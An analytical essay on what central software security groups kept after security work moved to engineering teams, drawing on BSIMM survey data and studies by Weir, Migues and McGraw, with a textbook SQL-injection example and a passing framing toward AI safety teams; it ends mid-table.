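# What central software security groups kept after security work moved into engineering teams, and what it suggests for AI safety teams

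## What central and embedded security work mean

Software security is the work of preventing, finding and repairing exploitable flaws in the programs a firm writes. Computer security is broader and also covers networks, office machines and staff passwords. During the 2000s a number of large firms set up specialist groups for software security, and Microsoft's company-wide security drive of 2002 was a prominent early case. Much of the work has since moved to the engineers who write the code, but specialists kept some of it. How the work was divided also matters to AI developers, who have to decide how much of their safety work belongs to a separate team and how much to the people who train and ship the models.

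### The group at the centre

Specialists of this kind usually form a software security group. Black Duck's *BSIMM14* (2023), an edition of a survey of firms' security programmes that has run since 2008, defines it as the internal group "charged with carrying out and facilitating software security". The definition covers two rather different jobs, doing security work and helping others do it, and most groups do some of each. Many firms call the group something else, such as application security or product security. It may start as one person, and it may sit in the corporate organisation, in engineering, or across both.

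*Four Software Security Findings* (McGraw, 2016) compared the software security groups of 78 firms. No two had the same structure, but the same subgroups recurred: policy, strategy and metrics; internal services for tools and for penetration testing; incident response; training; and vendor control. Authority over releases is not on the list, perhaps because it doesn't need its own department.

A security group is central if it serves many products and reports to none of their managers. Its members may be spread over corporate, engineering and other departments, as they are in the federated groups that Weir, Migues and Williams describe in *Exploring the Shift in Security Responsibility*. Security work is embedded when the people who do it belong to, or report to, the team that builds the product. A specialist whom the central group lends to a product team for one review is still central,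 while one whom the product manager hired is embedded, even if the two do the same job side by side.

### Why firms moved the work

Central security groups are small compared with the development staff they support. Across the 211 firms that Weir and colleagues studied, the median group had six people and the median development staff 800. *Positive impact of an SSG* (Migues, 2009) had earlier put the average in large organisations at a little under 100 developers and testers for each group member. The largest firms have proportionally fewer specialists. Among firms with 700 or more developers in Black Duck's 2023 data, half had fewer than 0.69 group members per 100 developers, or about one for every 145. One person cannot review the code of 145 developers, so a group of that size has to choose which products to review or find a way to get others to do the reviewing.

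The other problem was timing. According to Black Duck, firms noticed about twenty years ago that it was expensive to test for security defects only just before release, when a repair could delay the whole program. They adopted static analysis tools, which examine source code for dangerous patterns without running it, and tested earlier, when developers could fix flaws faster and more cheaply. This account is plausible, but Black Duck sells application security products and gives no measured cost comparison. Black Duck also describes a newer pressure from engineering teams that release software quickly and set up their own servers and networks. Checkpoints that security staff had designed for maximum assurance interfered with these teams' faster processes.

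McGraw, a co-author of the survey, calls it a myth that trained developers can do all the security work, and reports that no firm had carried out the surveyed activities without a central group. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because, as Weir and colleagues explain, assessors survey only firms that already have such a group. The surveys can therefore show how central groups divide the work with developers, but not how firms without one handle security.

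Many firms used security champions to connect the central group with developers. A champion is usually a developer, tester or architect who gets some extra training and takes on security duties while staying in a product team. Older surveys call the champions collectively the satellite. Champions set up scanning tools, sort real findings from false alarms, help colleagues with repairs, and warn the central group when a proposed rule would seriously disrupt a schedule. In the 2016 data, McGraw counted 2,111 champions and 1,084 central group members. But at least half of the firms that Weir and colleagues studied had no champions. Champions do embedded work even when they work closely with the central group, because they belong to product teams.

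### Five functions to follow

Nearly every account of what a central group does includes the same five functions. Black Duck's descriptions of individual activities are the most detailed source for the boundaries of each function. They remain current, as Black Duck (2026) reported no change to the framework's structure in its sixteenth edition, which covers 111 organisations.

Incident response means receiving reports of security failures, then investigating, containing and disclosing the failures. Firms divide this work among teams. A software security group may build its own response team or keep regular contact with one the company already has. A product security incident response team handles reports of flaws in products that customers already have. Black Duck notes that the engineers who wrote the code are often the ones who change it in an emergency. A central team can therefore take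 the report and run the response while the product team does all the repair work.

Penetration testing is an authorised attempt to break into a particular system to find its flaws. Testers may come from the central group, from a specialised team elsewhere in the firm, or from outside, and outsiders are especially useful for persuading executives that a problem exists. Offensive research is the open-ended search for new flaws and new methods of attack, not tied to any product's release date. Black Duck also distinguishes between penetration testers, who look for new instances of known weaknesses, and research groups, which invent attacks and work out defences against them. The two kinds of work are worth following together because they share skills and often staff, but a firm can disperse its testers and keep its researchers, or the reverse.

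Policy means the binding rules on what software may and may not do, together with the standards that explain how to comply. Black Duck says that "if it's not mandatory and enforced, it's not policy". By that definition, a rule requiring every payment application to follow a coding guideline is policy, but the guideline itself is not.

Shared tooling covers the scanners, test systems and code libraries that many product teams use. Some of these tools find mistakes, such as static analysis tools, and firms add custom rules to catch errors typical of their own code. Other tools prevent mistakes, as when the central group examines a login component thoroughly once and then offers it to everybody. A secure default is a library, template or build setting that gives developers the safe choice without effort.

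Release authority is the power to stop or delay a release, or to decide who may grant an exception. It usually works through checkpoints, points in development where software is checked against a security condition. A checkpoint need not block anything, but in the stricter arrangement that Black Duck describes, a project must either meet the condition or go through a defined exception process, and someone tracks the exceptions. In a common form of sign-off, the security group approves the criteria, and a risk owner, such as the head of a business unit, applies them and signs for the state of the software before release. For compliance risks, the security group may only advise. Whether a firm that divides the power this way has central release authority depends on which of at least four meanings of "central" is used.

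### One flaw, four kinds of central control

A central security group can do the security work itself, set the standards, own the tools, or hold a veto. Firms combine these roles freely, as the example of one ordinary flaw shows.

Suppose an online shop has a page where customers look up their orders by surname. The developer builds the database query by joining the text `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = '`, whatever the visitor typed, and a closing quotation mark. A visitor who types `x' OR 'a'='a` ends the quotation early and adds a condition that is true of every row in the table, so the page shows that visitor everybody's orders. This is a database-injection flaw. A short fix is to use a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as part of the command.

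The product team wrote this flaw and will repair it, perhaps with a champion checking the new query, so the work of writing and fixing is wholly embedded. It would be central if a member of the security group read the code before each release and corrected it, as might well happen at a small firm with one product.

A scanner, not the product team, found the flaw overnight and opened a ticket. The security group chose the scanner, pays for it, and wrote the custom rule that traces a visitor's input into a query. The group may never see this ticket, but its choices determine which flaws the scanner reports to every product team in the firm. If the group turns the rule off because it raises too many false alarms, every team loses the warning. Black Duck warns of a similar failure, in which a firm turns off nearly all of a tool's rules so that scans can keep up with rapid releases.

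The team now objects that only staff can reach the page. If the security group has written a standard that requires parameterised queries in all code, the objection fails. On Black Duck's view it should, because review against a coding standard is meant to be objective and should not turn into an argument about whether anybody could exploit the code. If each team sets its own standard, the shop's order page may ship with a flaw that the payments team would treat as an emergency.

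The power to block a release can be central or embedded. If a release is due on Thursday and the team has not yet tested its repair for a security flaw, somebody can block the release or excuse the flaw for thirty days. When that person works in the security group, the veto is central. When the engineering team's own vice-president decides, using criteria that the security group wrote, the veto is embedded and only the standard is central. Many firms now let the build system reject code automatically, but somebody can still change the setting or override the rejection. Whether the veto is central or embedded then depends on where that person works in the firm.

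The same flaw can also involve the other functions. If the scanner misses it, a penetration tester may find it, or an outsider may report it after release, which starts an incident response. A researcher may discover a form of injection that the scanner's rule does not recognise and write a better rule. If the firm's standard database library rejects joined-up text, the developer would have to work around the library to create the flaw.

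These kinds of control differ in how much effort they take. Performing the work takes more specialists as the amount of code grows. A standard or a scanning rule takes effort to write and maintain, but little more to apply to each additional query. A veto falls in between, taking little time if the approver sees only exceptions and a lot if every release needs a hearing. Based on the scarcity of specialists alone, one would expect the work itself to leave the central group first, and standards and tools to leave late or never. That is a guess from arithmetic, and particular firms may have done otherwise. If the work does move out this way, a company can truthfully announce that security is every engineer's job while its security group still writes the rules, runs the scanners and decides who gets an exception.

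### Kept, lost and restored

A function counts as kept if it was central to begin with, other security work moved out to product teams, and a central group still holds the function in at least one of the four senses. This excludes firms that never moved any security work, because they made no choice about what to keep. It also excludes functions that a firm created after the move and gave to a central group, because those are new. The group that holds the function doesn't have to be the original one, since firms rename groups and move them between executives, but it must still serve many products and report to none of them.

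The last condition is lenient. Under it, a firm that sends all its penetration testers to product teams still counts as having kept penetration testing if one person at the centre writes the testing standard. "Kept" alone would be misleading here, while "kept as a standard, performed by product teams" is accurate. Similarly, if the shop's security staff had once read every query by hand, the accurate description would be that the centre stopped reading queries but kept the tool.

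A function is lost when no central group holds it in any of the four senses, and restored when a central group takes it up again. Black Duck's assessors have seen security programmes "form, break up, and re-form over time", but periodic surveys can miss the break, so a firm that lost and restored a function can look like one that always kept it. Weir and colleagues found that, among the 70 firms assessed more than once by 2020, every firm with a group at one assessment also had one at the next. A firm that closed its group and opened another between assessments would still fit this finding. Telling the two histories apart requires dated records from particular firms of when a team closed, who took over its duties, and what happened before anyone rebuilt it.

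A firm that kept a function at the centre may need it there, or may simply have neglected to move it. A firm that gave up the central function and then paid to rebuild it offers stronger evidence that the function is needed there, because it has tried the alternative. Even so, the firm may have rebuilt it because of a new executive, a regulator's demand or bad publicity, and the dispersed arrangement may have been working tolerably well until then.

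## What central groups do in the BSIMM surveys

The BSIMM survey is the obvious source on what central groups do across many firms. Its founders designed it to let companies compare their security programmes, not to find out whether specialists or developers do the work. How much readers can learn from it about that division of work depends on what the assessors count.

### How an assessment works

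In late 2008, BSIMM's founders drew up a framework from their own knowledge of software security. They interviewed nine executives who ran security programmes, listed 110 activities that the firms carried out between them, and asked each firm to correct its own scorecard. By 2023, Black Duck and its predecessors had assessed 273 firms and had added some activities and dropped others. That year's edition, BSIMM14, covers 130 firms and lists 126 activities.

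The activities fall into 12 practices, three in each of four domains:

- Governance: strategy and metrics, compliance and policy, training.
- Intelligence: attack models, security features and design, standards and requirements.
- Development touchpoints: architecture analysis, code review, security testing.
- Deployment: penetration testing, software environment, configuration and vulnerability management.

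These headings don't match the five functions. Checkpoints and release sign-off belong to strategy and metrics, attack research belongs to attack models, and shared tools appear in several practices.

Assessors interview staff, in person where they can, and gather evidence. They credit an activity only if the firm performs it widely enough across the organisation, formally enough to repeat it, and in enough depth to manage the risk. Black Duck does not count in-house penetration testing, for example, that staff do in their free time or only in a crisis. Each activity scores one or zero, and a firm's score is the total. An observation rate therefore gives a bank with 30,000 developers the same weight as a company with 25.

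Black Duck defines an activity as something "carried out or facilitated by the SSG", so a firm can earn credit whether its specialists review designs themselves or train engineers to do so and then step back. A few activities do specify who leads. In BSIMM14, the central group led design reviews in 40 firms, and engineering teams led architecture analysis, a fuller review that also documents business risk, in 20. Both numbers were the same a year later among 121 firms. Central leadership seems to be about twice as common where assessors record who leads, but most firms did not earn credit for either arrangement.

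### Who takes part, and who runs the survey

BSIMM's founders began with nine firms they knew to have highly effective programmes, and every participant since has had a central group. If a company had found a way to handle security without specialists, its method would therefore have had little chance of getting onto the list of activities. InformIT reported that all thirty firms in the second edition agreed that their success depended on having a central group, but their agreement is weaker evidence because the survey included no firms without one.

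Black Duck, which publishes the BSIMM, also has a commercial reason to present more security activity, and a larger central programme, as better. Its September 2025 datasheet, *Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM)*, tells readers who have no software security programme that they need one, and promotes assessments that come with a personalised report for the board. The BSIMM's activity descriptions mention Black Duck's own methods among their examples. But the company has no obvious reason to exaggerate one activity relative to another, so comparisons between activities are safer than claims about how much security work firms need.

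A high score also does not show that a firm's software is safer. When the survey covered about 120 firms, eWeek reported that the precise relationship between BSIMM results and preventing data breaches was unknown. McGraw said that no firm had ever done everything on the list and that he did not recommend trying.

Year-to-year changes in the survey results need particular care because the set of participating firms also changes. For BSIMM14, Black Duck added 23 firms and dropped 23 whose data had become too old. It assessed 32 firms in the preceding twelve months, so if these included all the newcomers, only about nine existing participants were reassessed. The number of developers in the surveyed firms fell from 408,999 to 267,731 that year, mainly because large firms left the survey and smaller ones joined.

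### Rates for the five functions

The table lists the activities closest to each function, with shortened names. The BSIMM14 counts come from Black Duck's 2023 report and the BSIMM15 counts from the datasheet.

| Function | Activity | BSIMM14 (130 firms) | BSIMM15 (121 firms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident response | Run a response team or work regularly with one | 117 (90.0%) | 111 (91.7%) |
| Penetration testing and offensive research | Use outside testers | 114 (87.7%) | 104 (86.0%) |
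| Penetration testing and offensive research | Use testing tools in-house | 85 (65.4%) | 76 (62.8%) |
| Penetration testing and offensive research | Have a group that develops new attack methods | 20 (15.4%) | 24 (19.8%) |
| Policy | Create security policy | 101 (77.7%) | 94 (77.7%) |
| Shared tooling | Provide approved security features | 100 (76.9%) | 93 (76.9%) |
| Release authority | Have security checkpoints | 118 (90.8%) | 109 (90.1%) |
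| Release authority | Enforce checkpoints and track exceptions | 71 (54.6%) | 72 (59.5%) |
| Release authority | Require security sign-off before release | 77 (59.2%) | 69 (57.0%) |

The three activities with the highest rates don't require the central group to do the work or have the final say. A firm can get credit for incident response if its security group meets regularly with a response team that someone else runs. Outside testers are, by definition, not members of the group. A checkpoint counts even if failing it has no consequences.

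In BSIMM14, 118 firms had security checkpoints and 71 enforced them, so in at least 47 firms a team could fail a checkpoint and still ship. The central group in such a firm might collect every project's test results before release and give an opinion on whether the testing was sufficient, without trying to block the release. Black Duck presents this as a sensible first stage, in which a firm announces its conditions early and enforces them once most teams know how to pass. In Black Duck's *BSIMM16 Report* (2026), 100 of 111 organisations had checkpoints and 71 enforced them, so the gap between having and enforcing them fell from 36 percentage points to 26 in two editions. Black Duck credits earlier growth in enforcement to automation in the systems that build and release software. Changes in which firms took part may also have narrowed the gap.

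Even enforcement does not establish that the security group has a veto, because the activity does not specify who grants exceptions. For sign-off, the security group approves the criteria, but the risk owner signs. The risk owner may also have to acknowledge unrepaired critical flaws or skipped development steps. Informal acceptance of a risk does not count as sign-off. Sixty-three of the BSIMM14 firms also required sign-off for compliance risks, on which the group only advises. The survey is therefore fair evidence that central groups write release conditions, but much weaker evidence that they decide individual releases.

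Firms still rarely leave the decision to software. Eight BSIMM14 firms had automation that moved software from one stage of development to the next with little human involvement, up from five a year earlier, which Black Duck reports as 60% growth. The number was 11 in BSIMM15 and nine in BSIMM16.

### Policy and shared tools

Security policy and standards are common, but few firms enforce them strictly. In BSIMM14, 101 firms created policy and 94 created security standards, but only 19 had secure coding standards for particular programming languages, and four treated a violation of such a standard as enough reason to reject code. These low counts partly reflect how the activities are worded. A firm that sends code back because a scanner flagged it, rather than because it broke a written standard, may well get credit under another activity, and 74 firms required a security review of the code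 for every project.

With shared components, too, fewer firms follow the more demanding practices. A hundred firms gave their engineers approved security features, such as ready-made login or encryption functions, so that each team did not have to write its own. Forty-five supplied components that the security group had examined more rigorously than an ordinary project, and 22 required teams to take their security features from an approved list. A login library is a secure default in a strong sense only if it is the easiest choice or the only permitted one; otherwise it is a service. The survey is better at showing whether firms require a component than whether they make it the easiest choice. A specialised development team may build these components instead of the central group.

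In its commentary on BSIMM16, the newest edition, Black Duck focuses on artificial intelligence, which it calls the most significant shift in application security since the move to cloud-native systems. It describes programmes dealing with machine-written code that looks clean but omits security controls. The survey counts show a more modest change. The share of firms that create policy rose from 77.7% in BSIMM15 to 82.9% in BSIMM16, which fits the claim that governance is expanding. But only two firms in BSIMM16 had standards to guide the adoption of new technologies, up from none in BSIMM15. Black Duck also reports that leading organisations fold AI into their existing design reviews and risk assessments. If most firms do the same, little of that work would show up as a new activity.

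The larger change in BSIMM16 may be in how central specialists pass on what they know. The share of firms offering expertise through open channels, such as office hours or a chat room where any developer can ask a question, grew by 29%, from 31.4% to 40.5%. The number doing so rose from 38 to 45.

### Outside testers and attack research

Of the 130 firms in BSIMM14, 114 used outside penetration testers and 85 had their own testing capability, so at least 69 had both. Once outside testers have convinced executives that a problem exists, firms use them to check software before it ships or at regular intervals, which also shows whether their methods of preventing flaws are working. Black Duck considers testers who bring new experience and skills the most useful, which may explain why firms with their own testers also hire outsiders.

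Far fewer firms run deep penetration tests than ordinary ones. Thirty firms used outsiders to analyze a critical system in depth, which can include acting for an extended period as an attacker with a particular goal. Forty-two gave testers design documents, source code or earlier review results, and the testers used them. Fifty-five tested every application periodically. Most firms, then, don't use outside penetration testing to systematically cover everything they build.

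The survey cannot show how much penetration testing the central security group does, because in-house testers may work outside that group. It does show that firms split this work easily, with some of it done outside the company. A firm could move its testers into product teams, keep a contract with an outside company, and still earn the same two credits.

Attack research is much rarer but has spread quickly. The number of firms with a research group barely changed from the ninth edition to the twelfth, then jumped to 9 in BSIMM13 and 20 in BSIMM14. It reached 24 in BSIMM15 and 26 of 111 firms in BSIMM16, so the share rose from about 7% to 23% in three editions. Black Duck connects the growth with companies whose products run for years in places they do not control, unlike a website in the company's own data centre. A group can earn credit by extending an attack that someone else discovered,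 if it also works out ways to limit the damage and shares them inside the firm. Few of these groups are therefore likely to resemble Google's Project Zero, a well-known team that searches for unknown flaws in widely used software.

Similarly, more firms had basic incident response than its more demanding forms. Ninety-two BSIMM14 firms could make quick emergency changes to code under attack. Only 18 had a security group that rehearsed software crises, and 30 ran a bounty programme that paid outsiders for reporting flaws. Thirty-five gave the public a simple way to report flaws to security experts, up from 20 a year earlier, the largest increase of any activity. Outsiders notice at once when nobody handles their reports. The work is also hard to spread across dozens of product teams, because an outsider has no way of knowing which team to write to.

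### Size and structure

The median BSIMM14 group had 8.5 members. The average was 27.1, but it falls to 20.4 without one group of 892 people. The median group had 1.38 members per 100 developers, or about one for every 72. The average ratio was 3.87 per 100, but it falls to 2.09 without the ten firms with the highest ratios. The median firm had 121 applications. If a group of 8.5 people served that many, each member would have about 14 to look after, in addition to policy, training and meetings.

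In 2009, Migues described a ratio of about one specialist to 100 developers and wondered how it would change once the survey reached smaller organisations. Smaller firms turned out to have proportionally more specialists. Among the 64 BSIMM14 firms with fewer than 700 developers, the median was 2.33 specialists per 100 developers, more than three times the figure for larger firms. A security group needs at least one person, and in a company with 40 developers that is already 2.5 per 100.

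The average number of central security staff per 100 developers rose from 1.13 in the first edition to 1.37 in the tenth and 3.87 in the fourteenth, over years in which firms were supposed to be handing security to engineers. Smaller firms with higher ratios probably explain much of the rise. The median group was smaller in BSIMM14 than in the second edition, when InformIT put it at 13 people, and the number of developers in the survey nearly halved between the eleventh and fourteenth editions. Later totals don't clarify whether central groups grew. For BSIMM15, Black Duck reports 11,100 security professionals and 270,000 developers, the same rounded totals as the year before although there were nine fewer firms, so the company may have carried them over. *Exploring the Shift*, a study by Weir and colleagues of twelve years of the survey's data, examines the movement of work more directly.

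Black Duck describes five overlapping ways to organise a group:

- It can sell its services internally, in the sense that product teams come to it for testing or advice.
- It can set policy and check that teams adhere to it.
- It can combine policy and services.
- It can mirror the firm's business units, so that each unit has its counterpart.
- It can manage a matrix of experts who do security work across the development organisation.

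Security experts in a matrix structure may sit with developers every day, but they count as central because they report to the security group. Black Duck finds that a security group almost always coordinates security activities, even in the most distributed organisations.

Reporting lines vary less. In 67 of the 130 firms, the executive nearest to the group was the chief information security officer, and the group's leader was typically three or four steps from the chief executive. In roughly a quarter, the group reported through a chief product officer, a vice-president of products or a product security manager, compared with 2% in the fourth edition. Such a group can still serve many products, but when its leader wants to delay a release, the appeal may go to an executive who is also responsible for the shipping date. Counting checkpoints would not reveal this difference in reporting lines.

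### Champions

Eighty of the 130 firms had security champions. Champions were much more common in high-scoring firms. Of the 26 highest-scoring firms, 23 had them, compared with 47 of the 78 in the middle and 10 of the 26 lowest-scoring. Firms with champions had a median of 40, nearly five times the size of the median security group, so champions can reach far more teams than the specialists.

Black Duck presents champions as a way to enlarge a programme, and firms with them scored about 25% higher on average. Some of that difference comes from the scoring itself, which counts at least three activities that are nearly impossible without champions (creating a champions group, training it and spotting new members). Age may also explain some of it, since older programmes score higher and are more likely to have champions. Black Duck concedes that it lacks the data to tell cause from effect.

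Whatever the cause, champions appear alongside strong central programmes rather than replacing them. If trained developers could replace a security group, some firms should have many champions and few central activities. Those firms would fall in the bottom group, but 16 of its 26 firms had no champions at all. This test is imperfect because a firm that had replaced its group completely would have left the survey.

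### Older groups and younger ones

Black Duck also sorted the BSIMM14 firms by the age of their security groups, from 22 firms with groups less than eighteen months old to 19 with groups more than nine years old. The youngest groups already did relatively well in policy, standards and penetration testing. Black Duck thinks that these were probably in place beforehand, because of regulation or an existing network security department, and that penetration testing produces quick results. If so, some functions were already central before the firms had a software security group.

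Groups between three and four and a half years old invested in penetration testing and automated code review, and spent less time analysing designs manually. Compared with firms whose groups were six to nine years old, firms with groups older than nine years showed some of their largest increases in attack models, the practice that includes attack research, and in security features and design, which covers reusable components. The increase in security features and design was the largest for any practice between any two neighbouring age groups.

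The comparison is between different firms and does not follow the same firms over time, so it does not show that groups begin by testing and later move on to inventing attacks and building safe components. The firms with the oldest groups also differ from the rest. Financial companies make up 27% of them and 19% of the whole survey, and Black Duck attributes their jump in security testing to the many technology firms among them. Groups that were closed after four years are also missing from the nine-year-old groups, and those that survived may always have done more.

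Black Duck compared the same 18 firms at their first and third assessments. The number that published a security process for everyone to follow rose from 6 to 18, and the number with a policy rose from 7 to 13. In-house penetration testing spread from 10 firms to 14, and required use of approved security features from 2 to 6. None of the 18 had an attack research group at either assessment, so the growth of these groups in the full survey must have come from other companies. A firm that keeps a security group for years does not necessarily end up with researchers.

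Of these 18 firms, 16 had checkpoints at the first assessment and 17 at the third, while the number enforcing them rose from 5 to 10. That supports the idea that firms announce conditions first and enforce them later, although at least seven still had checkpoints without enforcement at the third assessment. Central and embedded work also grew together. The number of firms with champions rose from 5 to 13, and the number that assigned mentors to help developers with code review tools rose from 3 to 15, yet the number where the security group led design reviews also rose, from one to five. Some of the increases reflect changes in the industry over those years more than the age of the programme. None of the 18 firms had cloud security controls at the first assessment and ten had them by the third, by which time many companies had moved their software to the cloud.

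## Whether work moved from central groups to developers, 2008 to 2020

Weir and colleagues found that central security groups and developers both did more security work over time. If work had moved from the central groups to developers, the central groups should have done less. The analysis used the survey's records from 2008 to April 2020, which cover 322 assessments of 211 firms with about 675,000 developers in total. Assessors visited 141 of the firms once and the other 70 between two and five times. How far the finding answers the question depends on how Weir and colleagues decided which work was central, because that can't be determined from the survey's records alone.

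### Dividing up the activities

McGraw, Migues and West concede in *Building Security in Maturity Model (BSIMM) Version 9*, the survey's 2018 edition, that their descriptions often don't specify whether specialists, developers or testers carry out an activity. Weir and colleagues therefore had to judge this themselves. Two of them separately read the descriptions of all 121 activities and marked which ones the central group carried out and which ones development teams did, counting testers and operations staff as part of development teams. They then compared notes, coded all the activities again and settled the remaining differences by discussion.

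In the first round they agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.51. Kappa measures how much two people agree beyond what luck would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of zero means the coders agreed no more often than they would by chance, and a kappa of one means they agreed completely. If each coder marked about 60% of the activities as central, which was the authors' final share, random labeling in those proportions would produce agreement on 52% of the activities. A kappa of 0.51 would then mean that the coders agreed on just over three quarters of the 121 activities and disagreed on about 28.

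*Infiltrating Security into Development*, a 2021 companion study by Weir, Migues and colleagues, covers the developers' side of the same data. It reports the same first-round figure and attributes it to several difficulties in coding. One was how to classify work that specialists and developers did together, which the coders agreed not to count as the developers'. The others concerned separate questions, such as whether finding a design flaw counts as detecting a problem or preventing one. Kappa in the second round was 0.89.

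The final lists have 73 activities for the central group and 43 for developers, and five activities are on neither list. Shared activities can only be on the central list or among those five, so the central count is probably somewhat high.

| Domain | Central group's activities | All activities | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 31 | 35 | 89% |
| Intelligence | 23 | 28 | 82% |
| Development touchpoints | 11 | 30 | 37% |
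| Deployment | 8 | 28 | 29% |

About three quarters of the central activities are in the first two domains, which cover rules, training, standards and the study of attackers. Most work on particular programs went to developers. By the paper's classification, 41 of the central activities served developers, nine served management and 22 served both. The remaining one, the research team that invents new attacks, is classified as serving nobody outside the group, which is odd because that team is also supposed to work out defences.

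The coding splits nearly all of the five functions in two. Each percentage below is the share of assessments since 2015 in which assessors found the activity. For the central activities, only each firm's latest assessment counts.

| Function | Given to the central group | Given to developers |
|---|---|---|
| Incident response | Run or work with a response team (83%) | Make emergency changes to code (69%) |
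| Penetration testing | Test all applications periodically (22%) | Use outside testers (86%); use testing tools in-house (65%) |
| Policy | Create policy (63%); create standards (67%) | Use secure coding standards (7%) |
| Shared tooling | Build and publish security features (80%) | Use automated code review tools (72%) |
| Release authority | Have checkpoints (88%); enforce them (43%) | Make code review mandatory (35%) |

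The study surprisingly assigns only two of the seven penetration testing activities to the central group: periodic tests of every application and, by elimination, customising testing tools. Two researchers gave most of the testing to developers after reading the descriptions closely, which is some evidence that testing isn't obviously central work. But their choice is debatable, because a firm would be credited with developers' work even if all its testers sat in the central group, or if that group hired an outside consultancy. The study is therefore poor evidence either way on whether penetration testing stays central.

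### Both kinds of work grew

Security vendors and consultants call the move to earlier testing "shifting left". Weir and colleagues reasoned that if firms were doing this, central activities would decline and developers' activities would increase. For each assessment, they calculated the share of activities the firm performed in each of three categories: 63 central activities that serve developers, 31 that serve management, and 43 developers' activities.

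All three shares rose in the last years of the data, but central work for developers rose somewhat less than central work for management and developers' own work. The paper acknowledges that this does not support its hypothesis. The two central categories share 22 activities, so they were bound to move together to some extent.

The abstract of the published article by Weir and colleagues describes specialists' responsibilities shifting from supporting development teams to supporting the wider organisation. The shift was only relative, because central groups gave developers more support at the end of the period than a few years before, but their support for management grew faster.

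Changes in who took part complicate the trend. The average share of central activities fell between 2012 and 2016 and began to recover around 2017. Weir and colleagues suspect that the earliest participants were enthusiasts and that later ones had less advanced programmes. Tracking the same firms over time avoids this problem. McGraw and colleagues compared 42 firms at their first and second assessments, which were 27 months apart on average. The number of firms whose central group picked out risky code and reviewed it rose from 23 to 31, and the number whose central group could solve difficult design problems rose from 11 to 21. Automated code review, which Weir and colleagues classed as developers' work, also spread, from 25 firms to 35.

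Staffing trends also make a large handover of work before 2018 seem unlikely. Among firms with repeat assessments, central groups grew substantially between 2016 and 2018, then stayed about the same size or shrank slightly. The evidence for 2018 to 2020 is less clear.

Weir and colleagues also compared individual central activities in 2015–16 with those in 2019–20. The largest gains were mostly in setting rules and spreading them:

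- Firms with a board to review security standards rose by 25 percentage points, to 52%.
- Standard security terms for supplier contracts rose by 25 points, to 37%.
- Security material for newly hired engineers also rose by 25 points, to 37%.
- Publishing the firm's security process rose by 20 points, to 72%.

Nine of the ten largest gains were in governance or intelligence. The exception was assigning mentors to help developers use code review tools, which rose by 17 points to 40%.

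The falls were much smaller. The share of firms that kept a list of the most important bugs and used it to drive change fell 11 points, to 9%. Opportunistic code review by the central group fell four points, to 53%, and collecting and publishing stories of attacks fell four points, to 7%. None of the other seven largest falls exceeded two points. The survey averaged about 54 assessments in any two years, so four points is roughly two firms. Weir and colleagues suggest that development teams may have taken over code review and the modelling of attacks, but a change of two firms is very weak evidence for that, and central code review had become more common in the 42 firms that McGraw and colleagues followed.

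### Why a handover would not show

The study's main weakness is that it assigns each activity to one group for the whole twelve years. Suppose a bank had six penetration testers in its central group in 2012 and had moved them all into product teams by 2018. An assessor would credit the bank with in-house testing in both years. Weir and colleagues would count it as developers' work in both years, although no developer did any in 2012. If every firm had moved its testers like this, none of the three trends would have changed. The trends measure which kinds of activity firms took up. Weir and colleagues assumed who did each activity, based on the 2020 descriptions.

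That assumption probably fits the later years better than the earlier ones. According to the companion study, developers were increasingly doing work that firms would previously have left to the central group.

The central group also became harder to define. Synopsys (2020), which published the survey at the time, reported that security teams increasingly answered to a technology group or chief technology officer instead of the chief information security officer. That year it also widened its definition of a software security group to include groups made up entirely of engineering staff. If such a group answered to a single product's manager, its work would be embedded in the sense used here, but the survey would still count it as the central group's work.

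Design review offers the best evidence on whether work was handed over, because the survey records who leads it. McGraw and colleagues expected software architects to take over leading reviews from the central group as programmes matured, but in their 42 firms this did not happen. The number of firms where the central group led reviews rose from 10 to 15, while the number where architects led them fell from five to four. Among all 120 firms in 2018, the central group led reviews in 27 and architects in four.

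By 2023, the counts were 40 and 20, and the second covered engineering teams in general. Engineering-led reviews had spread quickly from a very low base, while reviews led by the central group had not declined overall. The path was uneven, since Black Duck reports that centrally led reviews dropped significantly in the previous edition. This is the only task for which these surveys address the question directly, but it can't represent all the others, and few firms had architects leading it.

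### What developers took on

The companion study sorts the developers' 43 activities into 20 that detect flaws, 16 that prevent them and seven that respond to flaws in released products. Twelve of the 43 each appeared in more than half of the assessments since 2015, and 92% of assessments found at least six of the twelve. They include outside penetration tests, automated code review and tracking bugs until they are fixed. Only two of the twelve are preventive. Firms with repeat assessments also tended to adopt these twelve before other developer activities, and to adopt detection slightly before prevention. The study's explanation is that prevention is harder to justify to a manager because nobody can identify the attacks it prevented.

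Developers' activities increased after 2015, with preventive activities roughly doubling from their 2015 level and detection growing by about 30%. This is weaker evidence of a trend than it looks. The authors had planned to test for steady growth from 2008 to 2020, which the data did not support, and they acknowledge that they chose the tests for the later rise after seeing the data. Part of the rise in prevention also comes from a change in what was assessed. The 2018 edition added three cloud computing activities that earlier assessments could not count, and at least two of them are among the 16 preventive activities.

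Those additions suggest a different reason why central and embedded work grew together. Engineers who began running their own servers took on security duties that no central specialist had performed before, so developers' work could grow without anything leaving the centre. The companion paper examined which activities firms took up at the same time, and the clearest group was three for cloud systems, including packaging programs in containers and managing the containers automatically. The paper described the rest of the pattern as close to random.

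The less common developer activities also clustered by job. Architects, for instance, tended both to standardise how they described their designs and to review high-risk ones, and release staff both wrote secure installation guides and signed code. Weir and colleagues infer that people in particular jobs push for developers' security work as much as the central group does. That is plausible, but the survey records only which activities appear together, not who proposed them.

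The companion study also reports that security professionals did less policing, because three of the five activities that firms most often dropped between assessments were ones it classes as imposed on developers by the central group: secure installation guides, secure coding standards and mandatory code review. There are reasons to doubt this reading. Mandatory code review was also among the five activities that firms most often adopted, at 20% against 13% for dropping it, and by 2023 more than half of the surveyed firms had it. Enforcement of checkpoints, a clearer case of policing, rose from 43% of firms in this period to 55% in 2023. Coding standards did decline steeply, from 40% of firms in the fifth edition to 8% in the ninth, but McGraw and colleagues' explanation is that many firms pick one showpiece activity in each area for their next round of investment and neglect the others.

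### Headcount and the authors' advice

Weir and colleagues found one strong statistical relationship. In 190 assessments since 2015, firms with more specialists and security champions combined tended to perform a larger share of the central activities (a correlation of 0.69). They measured the number of people on a logarithmic scale, so going from 10 people to 20 counts the same as going from 100 to 200. The relationship explains about 48% of the variation between firms (the square of the correlation), not 69% as the article states.

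| Measure (on a logarithmic scale) | Correlation with central activities | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
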